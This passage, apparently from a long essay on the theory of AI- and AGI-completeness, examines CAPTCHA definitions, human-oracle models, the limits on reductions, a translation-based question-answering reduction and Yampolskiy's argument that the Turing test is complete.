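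A program that always answers "house" is right 10 per cent of the time without looking at the image, so von Ahn and his co-authors only count accuracies above what the best constant guess achieves. Suppose a program that does read the image gets 96 per cent of mildly distorted words right but only 20 per cent of heavily distorted ones. If a tenth of the distortions are heavy, its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.884, and it does not solve the problem. If heavy distortions come up half as often, its accuracy is 0.922, which is enough to solve it. Only the task distribution D has changed, and Majumdar (2026) claims in *The Relativity of AGI* that AGI in general also depends on the task distribution.

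The function f allows only one right answer per instance. A heavy enough distortion could make "clear" and "dear" look identical, so the definition of the word problem assumes that two different originals never produce the same image. This assumption is harmless for distorted words, but a task like writing a letter of condolence has no single correct answer for f to return.

The instances also have a fixed size. Cryptographers who fear that someone can factor 1,024-bit numbers can switch to 2,048-bit numbers, but von Ahn and colleagues note that AI problems cannot be scaled up in this way. Testers can instead repeat the test. A program that passes 10 per cent of the time passes twice in a row 1 per cent of the time, whereas a person who passes 95 per cent of the time passes twice in a row about 90 per cent of the time. Repetition makes the test more secure, but it does not produce larger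 word-reading problems, so there is no growth in running time to call polynomial or exponential, and the time limit τ has to be a number of seconds.

### Hardness by agreement

In the same paper, a problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program solves it at that accuracy in that time, and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find. Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), remarks that this settles hardness by democratic consensus. Von Ahn and his co-authors had already argued that cryptographers also rely on agreement, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. They also count the human brain as a program, so nobody could prove that no program can do a task that people do.

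They also asked readers not to inspect their definition of an AI problem "with a philosophical eye", since they only needed it to cover some problems that researchers would agree were hard. Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, rejects this because solving the hardest problems in AI is supposed to amount to strong AI, and philosophers have long debated what strong AI would involve. Covering some hard problems is enough for a security test, but AGI-completeness is a claim about all human-doable tasks and so needs a definition that covers them all.

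When hardness is defined by agreement, it can also change over time. Distorted words are no longer hard for programs to read, although people read them as well as they did in 2003. A problem stays NP-hard even if someone finds a faster way to solve it, because NP-hardness is a relation between problems.

The CAPTCHA paper requires a reduction from the designer of a test, who must supply a program that solves some hard AI problem when given any solver for the test as an oracle. Breaking the test would therefore advance AI research. The paper also relates some of these problems to each other, since a program that could recover the original from a distorted image could also label the image, for example with the word it contains. But these reductions link only a few closely related recognition problems, not all the tasks that humans can do.

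Its human standard is very easy to meet. The fraction α only has to be above zero, so a single gifted person could bring a task into the class. There is also no time limit, and the definition covers tasks that people could finish only if they lived for hundreds of years. A useful standard has to account for the time people need, because with unlimited time and paper, factoring a 1,024-bit number by trying one divisor after another would count as something humans can do, although it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

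### A Turing machine that can question a human

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) replaces the oracle in Cook's query machine with a human, so that a Turing machine can send the human questions and compute with the answers. It measures the human's effort as well as the machine's, each as a function of the length of the input. According to a University of Illinois account of Amir's project, people easily understand language or work out what lawmakers intended, but machines struggle with both. The project was motivated by the lack of a theory of how such problems relate, since researchers had mostly studied them in isolation.

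If a machine can do a task alone, the human half of the pair is zero. The human half falls as AI improves, and Shahaf and Amir hoped that this would let researchers track progress without a separate measure for each problem. Šekrst reports that, in their analysis, turning printed or handwritten text into digital text probably takes a constant amount of human work and a polynomial amount of machine work. For example, a person might label a fixed number of samples of someone's handwriting, and the machine would read the rest, however many pages there were.

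Yampolskiy restates four versions of the human from their paper. In each, the human can decide a certain set of yes/no problems, such as whether a signature is forged or a contract contains a particular loophole:

- **Constant-time:** the human answers any question in a single step, however long the input.
- **Timed:** each problem comes with a function giving the time the human needs for an input of length n.
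- **Probabilistic:** each problem comes with a number p, the probability that the human answers correctly.
- **Paid:** each problem comes with a utility function, because people do better work when someone pays them.

Assuming a constant-time human understates the effort that long inputs require. The machine can copy the whole input into one question and return the answer, so every problem the human can decide takes one step of human effort plus the copying. A 300-page contract takes the human no longer than a two-line note. With a timed human who reads a page in two minutes, the contract takes ten hours. The timed human is still an idealisation, because the function gives a time for inputs of every length. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about two billion words in 50 years, and could not finish reading a longer question in that time.

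Majority voting can sometimes correct the probabilistic human's errors. If three experts each judge signatures correctly with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Asking one expert three times is much less useful, since she will probably give the same answer each time. If she always misses one type of forgery, repeating the question will not reveal it. Because p does not distinguish between occasional slips and a permanent blind spot, two humans with the same p can differ greatly in how useful they are to a machine.

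The paid human resembles an existing service, Amazon Mechanical Turk. As ACM Queue describes it, software posts tasks with a price, such as transcribing a podcast or describing a photograph. People choose tasks, submit their work, and are paid once the requester finds it acceptable. So whether people "can" do a task may depend on the budget, since few would transcribe ten hours of speech for ten cents. The service also needs somebody to decide what is acceptable, which the formal model leaves out by assuming that each question has a correct yes or no answer.

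### What a conversation costs

A conversation shows how much the answer depends on the human in the model. Suppose a machine has to hold a conversation of n sentences and gets all its replies from a human. If the human remembers the conversation, the machine sends each new sentence once, for a total of 20 sentences when n is 20.

Now suppose that the human forgets everything after each reply, or that a different worker answers each time. The machine has to resend the whole history with every new sentence. It sends one sentence, then two, then three, and so on up to 20, which makes 210 in total. In general the total is n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the conversation to 40 sentences raises it to 820. (This counts only the other speaker's sentences. Including the human's own earlier replies would roughly double the figures.)

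Whether the human's effort also rises depends on whether reading counts as effort. Šekrst gives Shahaf and Amir's complexity pairs for the three cases. In the table, O(n) means the effort grows in proportion to n, and O(n²) means it grows in proportion to n².

| The human | Sentences sent when n = 20 | Human effort | Machine effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the conversation | 20 | O(n) | O(n) |
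| Needs the whole history, but reads it at no cost | 210 | O(n) | O(n²) |
| Needs the whole history, and takes time in proportion to its length to read it | 210 | O(n²) | O(n²) |

The replies could be identical in all three cases, so the work required differs only because of the assumptions about the human's memory and reading.

Tasks also cannot always be ranked by these pairs. A method that requires O(n) human effort and O(n²) machine effort is neither better nor worse than one with the figures reversed, unless someone sets an exchange rate between hours of human work and hours of computing. Employers set such a rate when they compare wages with the price of computing, but it changes from year to year, and so would a theory built on it.

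### Classes defined by the need for intelligence

Shahaf and Amir measure how much human help a task takes. Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, instead sorted tasks by whether they need human-level intelligence at all. They wanted to explain why difficult problems like translation seem to be hard in similar ways. In Yampolskiy's summary, their framework has three groups:

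- **Non-AGI-bound** problems are of no interest to researchers working on AGI.
- **AGI-bound** problems require human-level intelligence to solve.
- **AGI-hard** problems are at least as hard as any AGI-bound problem.

This makes the requirement claim part of the class's definition, so membership is very difficult to establish. Showing that a problem is AGI-bound means ruling out every narrow way of solving it, whereas one verifier is enough to show that a problem is in NP.

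The definition of AGI-hard also has an awkward consequence if the middle group is empty. If each task has some narrow program that does it, then no problem is AGI-bound. Every problem, including adding two and two, then counts as AGI-hard, because there are no AGI-bound problems that it must be at least as hard as.

A class of human-doable tasks avoids both difficulties, because a person doing a task proves that it belongs. The class includes many easy tasks, such as putting names in alphabetical order, but this is harmless, just as it is harmless that NP contains P. A problem is then "AGI-hard" if every human-doable task reduces to it, whether or not people can solve the problem itself. The contents of the class still depend on which people are used as the standard.

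### The union of all minds and the average mind

Yampolskiy defines the human standard in two ways, each as a "human oracle", an imagined function that takes a string of text or data and returns another string. HumanBest combines all human minds, so it has every cognitive ability that any person has. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds as their number goes to infinity. A problem counts as an AI problem if a human oracle can solve it, and on that basis Yampolskiy argues that the Turing test is AI-complete.

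HumanBest is harder to define when people disagree. Suppose we ask two people whether 91 is prime, and one answers yes while the other answers no because 91 is 7 × 13. If we write each person as a list of question-answer pairs and take the union of the lists, it contains both "91, yes" and "91, no". A function has exactly one output for each input, so this union is not a function. To make it one, we need a judge to choose between the answers.

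For the question about 91, a short program can be the judge, because it can multiply 7 by 13. Every problem in NP has a verifier for its yes-inputs, by definition. But when doctors disagree about whether a patient will survive an operation, nobody can check the answer before the operation, and a panel that picks the best opinion would be using the same kind of judgement that HumanBest was meant to define.

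A perfect judge would be worse, because it would make the union far more capable than any person. Suppose that a computer picks a secret nine-digit number and eight billion people each guess at random. The chance that at least one guess is right is over 99.9 per cent. A perfect judge would always pick out the right guess, so guessing secret numbers would count as a human ability. The mistake is to let a different person be chosen as the expert on each instance after the fact. The CAPTCHA paper's condition avoids this by requiring the same person to be right across the whole distribution, which excludes guessing secret numbers because nobody can do it reliably.

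It is also unclear whether the minds in the union may combine their skills. Suppose that repairing a turbine requires an engineer's skills and a manual that exists only in Hungarian, which no engineer reads. An engineer and a translator could do the job together, but no one person could do it alone. The repair is therefore in the class only if people may work together, and the same goes for designing airliners and running hospitals. In that case, a machine that matched every individual expert would still have to coordinate the work to match the class. Yampolskiy says that HumanBest can repeat any cognitive ability of any human being, which suggests single minds, but "union" can be read either way.

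HumanAverage doesn't require choosing an expert, but it loses expertise. Suppose only one person in a thousand can prove a particular lemma, a small mathematical statement used in a larger proof. If everyone is asked for a proof, the most common response will be "I don't know", and there is no way to average the few proofs with the other responses. HumanAverage therefore can't prove the lemma, though thousands of mathematicians may be able to do so quickly.

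Turning the task into a yes/no question gives an odder result, because the outcome then depends on the prejudices of people who cannot do the task. Suppose that the lemma is true, that one person in a thousand knows this, and that the rest guess. If the guesses split evenly, 50.05 per cent of people answer correctly, which is enough for a reliable majority if there are infinitely many people. But if 51 per cent of the guessers answer "false", the share of correct answers drops to about 49.05 per cent and the majority is reliably wrong. Yampolskiy allows for other ways of aggregating answers, like those in James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*. These can work well for estimating the number of coins in a jar, but they need answers that can be combined sensibly.

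A third option is to describe one idealised person. *A Definition of AGI*, a recent proposal by a large group of researchers, does this with a well-educated adult as its model. One person gives one answer at a time, so no judge is needed to reconcile disagreements. But well-educated adults have not all studied the same subjects. If the model person is trained as a lawyer, a surgeon and a chemist, the standard moves back towards HumanBest.

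The choice affects which tasks can be complete. The best specialists can do every task that the well-educated adult can do, so the adult's class lies inside the specialists' class. A task that is complete for the larger class is also hard for the smaller one, because everything in the smaller class reduces to it. But it may not belong to the smaller class, since the adult may be unable to do it. A task that is complete for the smaller class need not be hard for the larger one. An oracle that handled any ordinary office correspondence might help with everything the adult does and still be no use for proving the lemma. Two people who disagree about whether such a task is AGI-complete may have different human standards in mind.

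### What tools the human may use

A definition of "human-doable" has to state the tools and the deadline, even if the human is a single named person. For example, multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the schoolbook method takes about a million small steps. Almost nobody could do it in their head. With paper, at one step a second, it would take nearly twelve days without a break. With a computer, it takes no noticeable time.

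Some computer help seems unavoidable. Yampolskiy lets his human oracle call ordinary programs. His example is a video that arrives as a string of 0s and 1s, which people can understand only after a program plays it. Refusing this help would exclude nearly all visual work from the class for no good reason. But if the human may call any program, a beginner could use a chess program to beat every grandmaster, and superhuman chess would count as a human ability.

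The problem is worst when the tools include AI. If people may use the best AI system available, whatever that system can do is human-doable, because a person can pass on the question and copy out the answer. The class would grow with every new system, and no machine could do a task outside it. An AGI defined as a machine with the breadth of an unaided human would fall behind the standard as the tools improved.

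One way to prevent this is to allow only tools that change the form of the input, such as a video player or a program that reads text aloud. The line is not always sharp, since a spelling checker does a little of a writer's work and a translation program does nearly all of a translator's. A more flexible approach is to keep Shahaf and Amir's pair and count everything a computer does in the machine half. Playing the video then adds machine work roughly in proportion to its length, and the chess program's long search counts as a large amount of machine work, even though the human only clicks a few times. Anyone defining the class can set a limit on each half, for example eight hours of human work and only enough computing to display the input, and say which tasks fall within both limits.

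## Choosing a reduction that does not do the work itself

A claim of completeness also depends on what the reduction is allowed to do, so it can be empty even when the class of tasks and the human standard are fixed. Suppose a novelist dictates a book to a typist. If the novelist counts as the reduction and the typist as the solver, then writing novels reduces to typing. Architects, tax advisers and mathematicians can dictate their work too, so typing would be complete for every task that produces a document, even though the typist contributes only keystrokes.

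### Reductions that ignore the solver

Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems in P. Polynomial-time reductions, which are used to define NP-completeness, cannot separate those problems from the rest of P. If a problem in P counted as P-complete whenever every other problem in P reduced to it in polynomial time, then every problem in P would qualify. As Aaronson points out, this is because a polynomial-time procedure can ignore the oracle and solve the original problem itself.

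Requiring many-one reductions hardly stops the reduction from doing the work itself. For example, primality reduces to the trivial problem of deciding whether the input is the digit 1. The reduction tests whether the number is prime, which takes polynomial time, and outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, so the oracle only has to recognise a 1.

The usual remedy is to give the reduction much less memory. In a log-space reduction, the machine can reread its input any number of times, but its working memory is limited to roughly log n bits for an input of length n. A position in an input of a million symbols takes 20 bits to store, so the machine can keep track of a few positions and little else. This is enough for many useful translations. For example, the construction that turns a formula into a graph compares two literals at a time, so the machine only has to store two positions in the formula.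 Researchers believe that log-space machines cannot solve every problem in P, but nobody has proved it.

Aaronson's general rule is that the reducing procedures must be proven or conjectured to be weaker than the class. NP-completeness relies on the conjecture that P does not equal NP. If they were equal, a polynomial-time reduction could solve any problem in NP by itself, and even recognising the digit 1 would be NP-complete. The same difficulty arises in the class of problems solvable in log space, where nearly every problem is complete under log-space reductions. Distinguishing between those problems takes a still weaker kind of reduction.

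Aaronson applies the rule to an argument in the philosophy of mind that Hilary Putnam and John Searle each made a version of. The laws of physics take each possible initial state of a waterfall to some final state. Suppose we label one initial state "chess position 1" and the final state it leads to "the best move in position 1", and label the other states in the same way. The waterfall then plays chess under these labels and factors numbers under different ones. The argument concludes that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer.

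Aaronson points out that a program using the waterfall to choose a move would have to convert the chess position into an initial state, let the water run, and convert the final state into a move. But whoever attached the labels had to know the best moves already, so these conversions would solve the chess problem and the water would be irrelevant. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, with similar time and memory requirements. The conjecture is hard to doubt, but he offers no proof, which would depend on the physics of waterfalls and on how the states are written down.

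The choice of encoding can also hide the work of solving a problem. If whole numbers always arrived as lists of their prime factors, factoring them would be trivial. Aaronson answers that every computational problem includes a commitment about how to write its inputs and outputs. If encoding waterfall states already required solving chess problems, calling the result just a waterfall problem would be misleading.

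### Prompts, programs and people as reductions

For human tasks, the reduction could be a prompt, a program that calls the solver and processes its replies, or a person who splits a job into parts. Any of these can contain the skill that the solver is supposed to supply.

The risk is most obvious when a person carries out the reduction. The class consists of everything people can do, so a competent person with unlimited time can do any task in it without help. Letting such a person carry out the reduction makes every task complete, which repeats the mistake of using polynomial-time reductions for P.

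Using programs as reductions raises the same problem if AGI is possible. Some program could then do every human task, so it could serve as a reduction from any task to any other by doing the first task without using the solver for the second. A definition that requires only that a reduction exist covers all possible programs, including those nobody has written.

A prompt can also contain the skill. The prompt for Qiu's transformer contained the complete method for the task, and a long enough prompt could contain the complete method for preparing tax returns. Such a prompt would reduce preparing tax returns to following instructions, but it would contain most of the accountant's knowledge.

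Banning skill altogether would be too strict. Karp needed considerable ingenuity to find his reductions, but applying them takes none. A clerk could use his rule for turning clauses into inequalities on any formula without being able to tell whether the formula was satisfiable. Similarly, an expert could design a prompt or program for a human task, as long as whoever or whatever carries it out could not do the task alone. She should also have to finish the design before she sees the instances, so that she cannot include the answers.

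The person designing the reduction could still include general knowledge in the prompt, such as an entire medical textbook. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the solver is supposed to contribute. The textbook is fine if she claims only that the solver can read and reason, but not if she claims that the task contains all of medicine, because then the solver has to supply the medical knowledge.

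### Replacing the solver with a poor one

A practical test is to keep the same reduction, replace the solver with a poor one, and see whether the result survives. If it does, the reduction is solving the problem itself. If a slow, careless typist replaces a novelist's usual one, the book arrives late and full of spelling mistakes, but it is still the same book, so the novelist's success is not evidence that typing is AGI-complete.

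The replacement solver has to be poor but still usable. A typist who hit keys at random would ruin the novel, which would show only that the novelist needs some typist. It also helps to keep the good solver and weaken the reducer. If a clerk with no gift for fiction dictates to an excellent typist, they won't produce a novel, so the skill must have been the novelist's.

An experiment on translation comes close to this test. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) asked language models to choose between two French translations of a sentence. In one item, someone who has not been to the river for a while is glad to see "it" again. The French translation of the previous sentence uses the feminine *rivière*, so "it" must be *la*, not *le*. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

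One of the prompts gave a step-by-step method, including a step for finding the words that the pronoun refers to. With this prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.97, Phi-4 0.87 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 0.81, so the results depended partly on the solver and not only on the instructions. Compared with a plain prompt, the instructions raised GPT-4o's score from 0.92 to 0.97 but lowered GPT-4's from 0.95 to 0.88. Ataee and colleagues conclude that prompts of this kind mostly help models that are already good, but GPT-4's result does not fit that pattern well.

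### Limits on time, length, hours and calls

The poor-solver test can expose a bad reduction once someone has built it, but a definition of completeness has to state in advance which reductions are allowed.

Polynomial time is a poor limit on the reduction because human tasks come in limited sizes. A program that looks up every answer in a gigantic table meets that limit, and so might a program with general intelligence.

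Limiting **program length** excludes the table. It would also exclude a hidden AGI if the limit were shorter than the shortest AGI program, but nobody knows how long that is. Short programs can solve many problems by brute force given enough time, so running time needs a limit too. The length must also count everything the program uses, including any language model it downloads.

**Human hours** are a natural measure when a person carries out the reduction, but an hour of a specialist's work can involve more skill than a month of a novice's. Comparing the hours spent on the reduction with the hours the same person would need without the solver is more informative. If an editor could write a report alone in ten hours, but spends nine hours dividing it up and correcting the parts, the solver has saved her one hour. Setup time should be counted separately from time spent on each instance. A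 hundred hours spent writing instructions is negligible if the instructions work for a million tax returns, but ten minutes of expert attention to each return adds up to about 167,000 hours.

**Limiting the number of calls** to the solver does not limit the reducer's own abilities, since a program that makes no calls satisfies the limit. The limit is still useful because without it a reduction could replace skill with brute force. For example, if the solver only judges whether a text is a good answer, a program could submit all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 eight-bit characters.

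A workable definition could combine these limits, for example by allowing 1,000 lines of code with no other AI inside, a minute of computing per instance and 10,000 calls. These numbers are arbitrary, and reductions with fixed limits don't chain as polynomial-time reductions do. If reducing B to C and C to D takes 10,000 calls each, reducing B to D may take 100 million. Each task might therefore need its own direct reduction to the supposedly complete one, instead of being linked through other tasks in a tree like Karp's.

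### Reducing question answering to translation

Translation is often cited as an AI-complete task, usually on the grounds that a translator has to understand the text. That is a claim about what translation requires, and it does not show how to use a translator to solve other tasks. The following attempt to use one for question answering is an illustration, not a published result.

Submitting a question to a translation solver does not answer it, because the solver returns only translations. Given "Is 7,919 prime?", it would return the same question in French. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that Google Translate's Advanced mode sometimes answers questions instead of translating them, but that is a fault in the product.

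A translation can, however, contain information that the original leaves unstated. In *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, Davis (2016) describes a general way to construct such cases, which is to find a distinction that the target language requires and the source language lacks, then write a text from which a reader has to infer the missing information. In an early example from Terry Winograd's 1970 doctoral thesis, city councilmen refuse a group of women a permit to demonstrate because "they" fear violence or, in another version, because "they" advocate it. French uses *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the women, so the translator has to work out which group is more likely to fear violence and which to advocate it.

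The same device can carry any yes/no question:

> If 7,919 is prime, Marie wins; otherwise Paul wins. The winner smiled.

French nouns for people often have masculine and feminine forms, and articles and adjectives agree with them, as Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre (2025), in *FairTranslate*, explain. The winner is *la gagnante* if Marie wins and *le gagnant* if Paul does. Since 7,919 is prime, the second sentence should be "La gagnante a souri." The whole reduction has four steps:

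1. Rewrite the question as a statement that is either true or false.
2. Put the statement into the template in place of "7,919 is prime".
3. Have the solver translate the result into French.
4. Return "yes" if the translation contains "la gagnante" and "no" if it contains "le gagnant".

Each call yields one bit, so repeated calls can spell out longer answers. Computers commonly store a letter as eight bits, and an uppercase P is 01010000. To find the capital of France, the procedure starts with the statement "The first bit of the name of the capital of France is 1", then does the same for each later bit. Marie wins on the second and fourth calls and Paul on the other six, which gives P. The name "Paris" takes 40 calls, and an answer of 1,000 characters takes 8,000.

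When a question has many good answers, all the bits must come from the same one. For a poem, the procedure can use each call to check whether some good poem begins with the bits found so far followed by a 1. If not, the next bit is 0. Each call depends on the results of earlier ones, which makes this a Turing reduction, like the search for a satisfying assignment one variable at a time. When there is only one right answer, the calls don't depend on one another, so all 8,000 little stories could go into a single long text. A limit on the number of calls therefore means little without a limit on the length of each.

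This reduction does well on the poor-solver test. The template and the program contain no arithmetic or geography, and if the translator always uses the masculine, every bit is 0. In July 2016, Davis found that Google Translate, Bing and Yandex all used the masculine *ils* even for girls who sang a song and danced.

Errors are a more serious obstacle. NLLB, a dedicated translation system, scored only 0.64 on Ataee and colleagues' pronoun test. If a translator got 97 per cent of the bits right, which was GPT-4o's score on much easier inferences, and its errors were independent, about 22 per cent of the characters would be wrong. In the version where each question depends on the previous answers, one early error could also make later answers wrong. To have a 90 per cent chance of getting all 8,000 bits right, the translator could make only about one error in 76,000 calls.

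### When a correct translation gives no answer

Even a perfect translator might not reveal who won. "La personne qui a gagné a souri" ("the person who won smiled") is good French, and *personne* is feminine whether the person is Marie or Paul. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) commissioned professional translators to write gender-neutral versions of sentences in Spanish, German and Greek. When several translators worked on the same sentence, they chose identical neutral wording in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases, so there are many ways to avoid specifying gender.

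Savoldi and colleagues treat a neutral translation as appropriate when the English leaves the gender open. It is debatable whether the story about Marie and Paul leaves it open. No "he" or "she" refers to the winner, but a reader who knows that 7,919 is prime can work out the winner's gender.

Using objects instead of people removes the social reason for avoiding gender. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) cites an English-German example with a shovel, which is feminine in German, and a rake, which is masculine, so the translator has to choose between *sie* and *er* for "it". The same method can work in French with "If 7,919 is prime, I will bring the shovel; otherwise I will bring the rake. It is heavy." The last sentence becomes "Elle est lourde" for the shovel and "Il est lourd" for the rake, but a translator could also write "C'est lourd", which fits both.

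A masculine form is not always an answer, either. *ConGA* (2026) reports that two translation models mostly chose the masculine when the English gave no clue to gender. A human translator might do the same, since, as Jourdan and colleagues note, French tradition has treated the masculine as neutral. To detect a default, the procedure can send a second version with Marie and Paul swapped. If both winners come back masculine, the translator has not answered the question, and that bit is still unknown. This check doubles the number of calls to 16,000.

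Human translators also cannot settle every question. Checking 7,919 by hand takes 23 divisions, one for each prime up to 83, which is tedious but possible. If the story turned on an unsolved problem in mathematics, no translator could know who had won. Whether the reduction works therefore depends on what a correct translation has to do:

| Requirement for a correct translation | Does it answer the question? | Can people meet it? |
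|---|---|---|
| Natural French with the same meaning | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Gender marked whenever the translator could work it out in the time allowed | Yes, if the question is within the translator's reach | Yes |
| Gender marked correctly in every case | Yes | No |

Under the strictest requirement, all question answering reduces to translation, but translation is then no longer human-doable, so it cannot be AGI-complete. Under the intermediate requirement, the result depends on which human sets the standard. A translator with an ordinary education could settle the question about 7,919 but not a difficult medical diagnosis, while Yampolskiy's HumanBest, which has every ability that any person has, could settle both.

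Scores on real tests also depend heavily on the requirement. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from languages such as Indonesian and Finnish, whose pronouns do not show gender. Some of the test sentences contain enough context to choose a pronoun. For example, Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music, and one of them wants to be a professional athlete. GPT-4 chose correctly in 89 per cent of these sentences and Google Translate in 55 per cent. In the other sentences, nothing determines the gender, and the reference translations use "one". With those included, GPT-4 scored 36 per cent. The tested systems also left out up to 32 per cent of the text in sentences that required reasoning, and an omission could remove the word the reduction needs.

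Translators almost never receive texts whose grammar depends on whether a number is prime. Under von Ahn and colleagues' definition, a translator could therefore get every such text wrong and still count as solving translation. Zahraei and Emami trained an older translation model, mBART-50, on 5,430 examples of the kind of sentence they study. It came close to GPT-4 on those that need inference, though nothing in that training would teach it to test for primes.

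The reduction thus needs a translator that handles every possible text, marks gender whenever it can, and works out whatever the text leaves unstated. A person with the right knowledge could do this, but these requirements make question answering part of the definition of translation, much as a convenient encoding could build chess into the waterfall. By Aaronson's reasoning, it would be misleading to call the resulting task just translation.

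## Proving a first complete task: the Turing test

Reducing question answering to translation makes translation complete only if question answering is already complete. Someone therefore has to prove a first task complete by showing that every task a human can do reduces to it. Rogaway (2010), in *The Cook-Levin Theorem*, calls the first NP-complete problem the hardest to get, because there is no earlier one to reduce from.

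Yampolskiy proposed the Turing test as the first complete problem for human tasks. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Turing described the test in 1950 as an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges text with a human and with a computer pretending to be human, and tries to identify the computer.

### Yampolskiy's definitions and proof

Starting from AI problems, which are those that a human oracle can solve, Yampolskiy defines three terms:

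- **AI-complete:** the problem is an AI problem, and a polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into it.
- **AI-hard:** some AI-complete problem Turing-reduces to it in polynomial time.
- **AI-easy:** it Turing-reduces in polynomial time to some AI problem.

Sorting ten billion names is AI-easy, although no person could finish it, because a program can do it without consulting the oracle. By the definition of AI-hard, if no problem is AI-complete, then no problem is AI-hard, however difficult it is, so Yampolskiy's scheme needs at least one complete problem.

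His proof that the Turing test is complete has two parts. The test is an AI problem because it measures whether a contestant performs like a human, which a human oracle does by definition. The test is hard for the class because every AI problem can be reduced to it. Each problem has an input string that encodes the problem and an output string that encodes the solution, and the reduction uses the input as a question in the test and the output as the expected answer.

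For example, the reduction could send the contestant a contract with the question "Does this contract let the tenant leave early?" and return the contestant's answer. The reduction contains no legal knowledge, so a poor contestant would give poor answers. Yampolskiy adds that someone could in theory build a complete test with one question from every problem the oracle can solve. This would still be a weak check, since each problem has infinitely many inputs.

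### Seeming human and giving the right answer

The two parts of the proof assume different kinds of human. To cover the whole class, the contestant must have every ability that any person has, like Yampolskiy's HumanBest. But a contestant who could prove any lemma, diagnose any disease and speak every language would not pass for a person. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote Turing's remark that "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic would unmask a machine, which should therefore make deliberate mistakes. If asked to prove an obscure lemma, a good contestant would say it had no idea how, which would help it pass but wouldn't solve the problem.

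Using HumanAverage throughout removes the conflict but limits the class to what the average mind can do. Alternatively, the judge could expect HumanBest's answers and mark down anything worse. The proof then works, but the contestant is no longer imitating an ordinary person.

Evasion causes a similar difficulty. The chatbot A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, a contest based on five-minute Turing tests, in 2000, 2001 and 2004. Trazzi and Yampolskiy report that it had no representation of knowledge and chose its replies from a very long list. Eugene Goostman convinced 33 per cent of judges while posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy with poor English. If a judge asks this boy a tenant's question about a lease, "I am only thirteen" is a convincing reply, but it doesn't help the tenant. The reduction works only if the contestant must answer every question as well as it can.

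Trazzi and Yampolskiy also argue that giving a machine a full specification of the limits of human cognition is AI-hard, because the machine could use it to pass the Turing test. The specification would cover which questions a human can answer in a given time and which answers humans are likely to give. The argument is valid, but a specification that includes people's likely answers already contains most of what a machine needs to pass.

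### The resemblance to bounded halting

Yampolskiy's class consists of the problems a human oracle can answer, and passing the unrestricted Turing test requires answering any of them as the oracle would. The test's completeness therefore follows almost directly from the definition of the class, much as the completeness of bounded halting follows from the definition of NP. The proof for bounded halting involves slightly more, because it relies on the fact that one machine can simulate any other, while Yampolskiy assumes an oracle that can handle any human problem given to it as a string.

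An uninformative first problem can still be useful. Rogaway says the choice of the first NP-complete problem matters little, as long as it can be reduced to others. Bounded halting could have been the first, but reducing it to satisfiability would then have taken essentially all of Cook's work. Whether the Turing test is a good first task likewise depends on which other tasks it can be reduced to.

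### Question answering and speech

Yampolskiy first reduces the Turing test to question answering. The procedure turns each of the judge's messages into a question for a question-answering solver and sends back the answer. Since a judge may ask "And what about the other one?", the questions must be able to include earlier parts of the conversation. Without that, he writes, the problem was already within reach of machines like IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against human champions at Jeopardy!. The term "question answering" thus covers both answering quiz clues, as Watson did, and what the reduction requires, which is reading a full transcript and working out what a person would type next.

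He then reduces question answering to speech understanding, using text-to-speech software to read the question aloud. Shahaf and Amir had already proposed a similar reduction for language understanding. The software doesn't supply the answer, so the speech-understanding system still has to. But the reduction succeeds only if "understanding" speech includes answering spoken questions, since a perfect transcription system would just return the question in writing.

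The same method would work for vision, by photographing a typed question and showing the picture to a vision system that answers questions. Yampolskiy, following Shapiro's survey, lists vision among his main candidates but gives no reduction for it. His other candidates, also without reductions, include foreign policy, dreaming, and working out which sense of a word a writer intends.

In both of Yampolskiy's reductions, the solver must answer questions as well as a human, which he says human oracles can do "based on their definition". The reductions change how the question reaches the solver but not what the solver has to do. Converting a formula into a graph, by contrast, turns a problem about logic into one not defined in terms of logic.

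### Why programming is hard but not complete

Programming comes closest to a different kind of task. Yampolskiy defines it as turning a description in ordinary language into source code that satisfies all explicit and implicit requirements. His example is a student told to write a program that plays tic-tac-toe. Nobody tells the student that each move should take less than a minute, but a student with common sense will infer it.

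The Turing test can be reduced to programming by turning each message S from the judge into an assignment to write a program that responds to S as an average human would. The assignment can include the transcript so far. Running the program produces the reply. Programming is therefore AI-hard, but Yampolskiy holds that it isn't AI-complete because humans can't do every programming assignment. His example is "Write a program to pass Turing Test", which was not known to be an AI problem.

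However, the reduction never uses such an assignment. If the judge types "Did you sleep well?", a correct solution is a single line of code:

> print("Not really, the neighbours had a party.")

Anyone who can hold a conversation and write a print statement can do this. If programming includes only assignments of this kind, humans can do it and it is hard for the class, so it is AI-complete by Yampolskiy's definitions. But the programmer has to think of the reply before writing the code, so the task is question answering with a print statement added.

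A simpler reason programming looks different from question answering is that Yampolskiy holds the two to different standards. A judge can ask whether a given program will ever halt, and no human can answer every such question. Yampolskiy counts question answering as human-doable anyway because he requires only answers "at a level of a human". For programming, he requires code that meets every requirement. Programming would be complete if he required only human-level performance, and question answering would be hard but not complete if he required a correct answer to every question.

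### From a few minutes of conversation to an oracle

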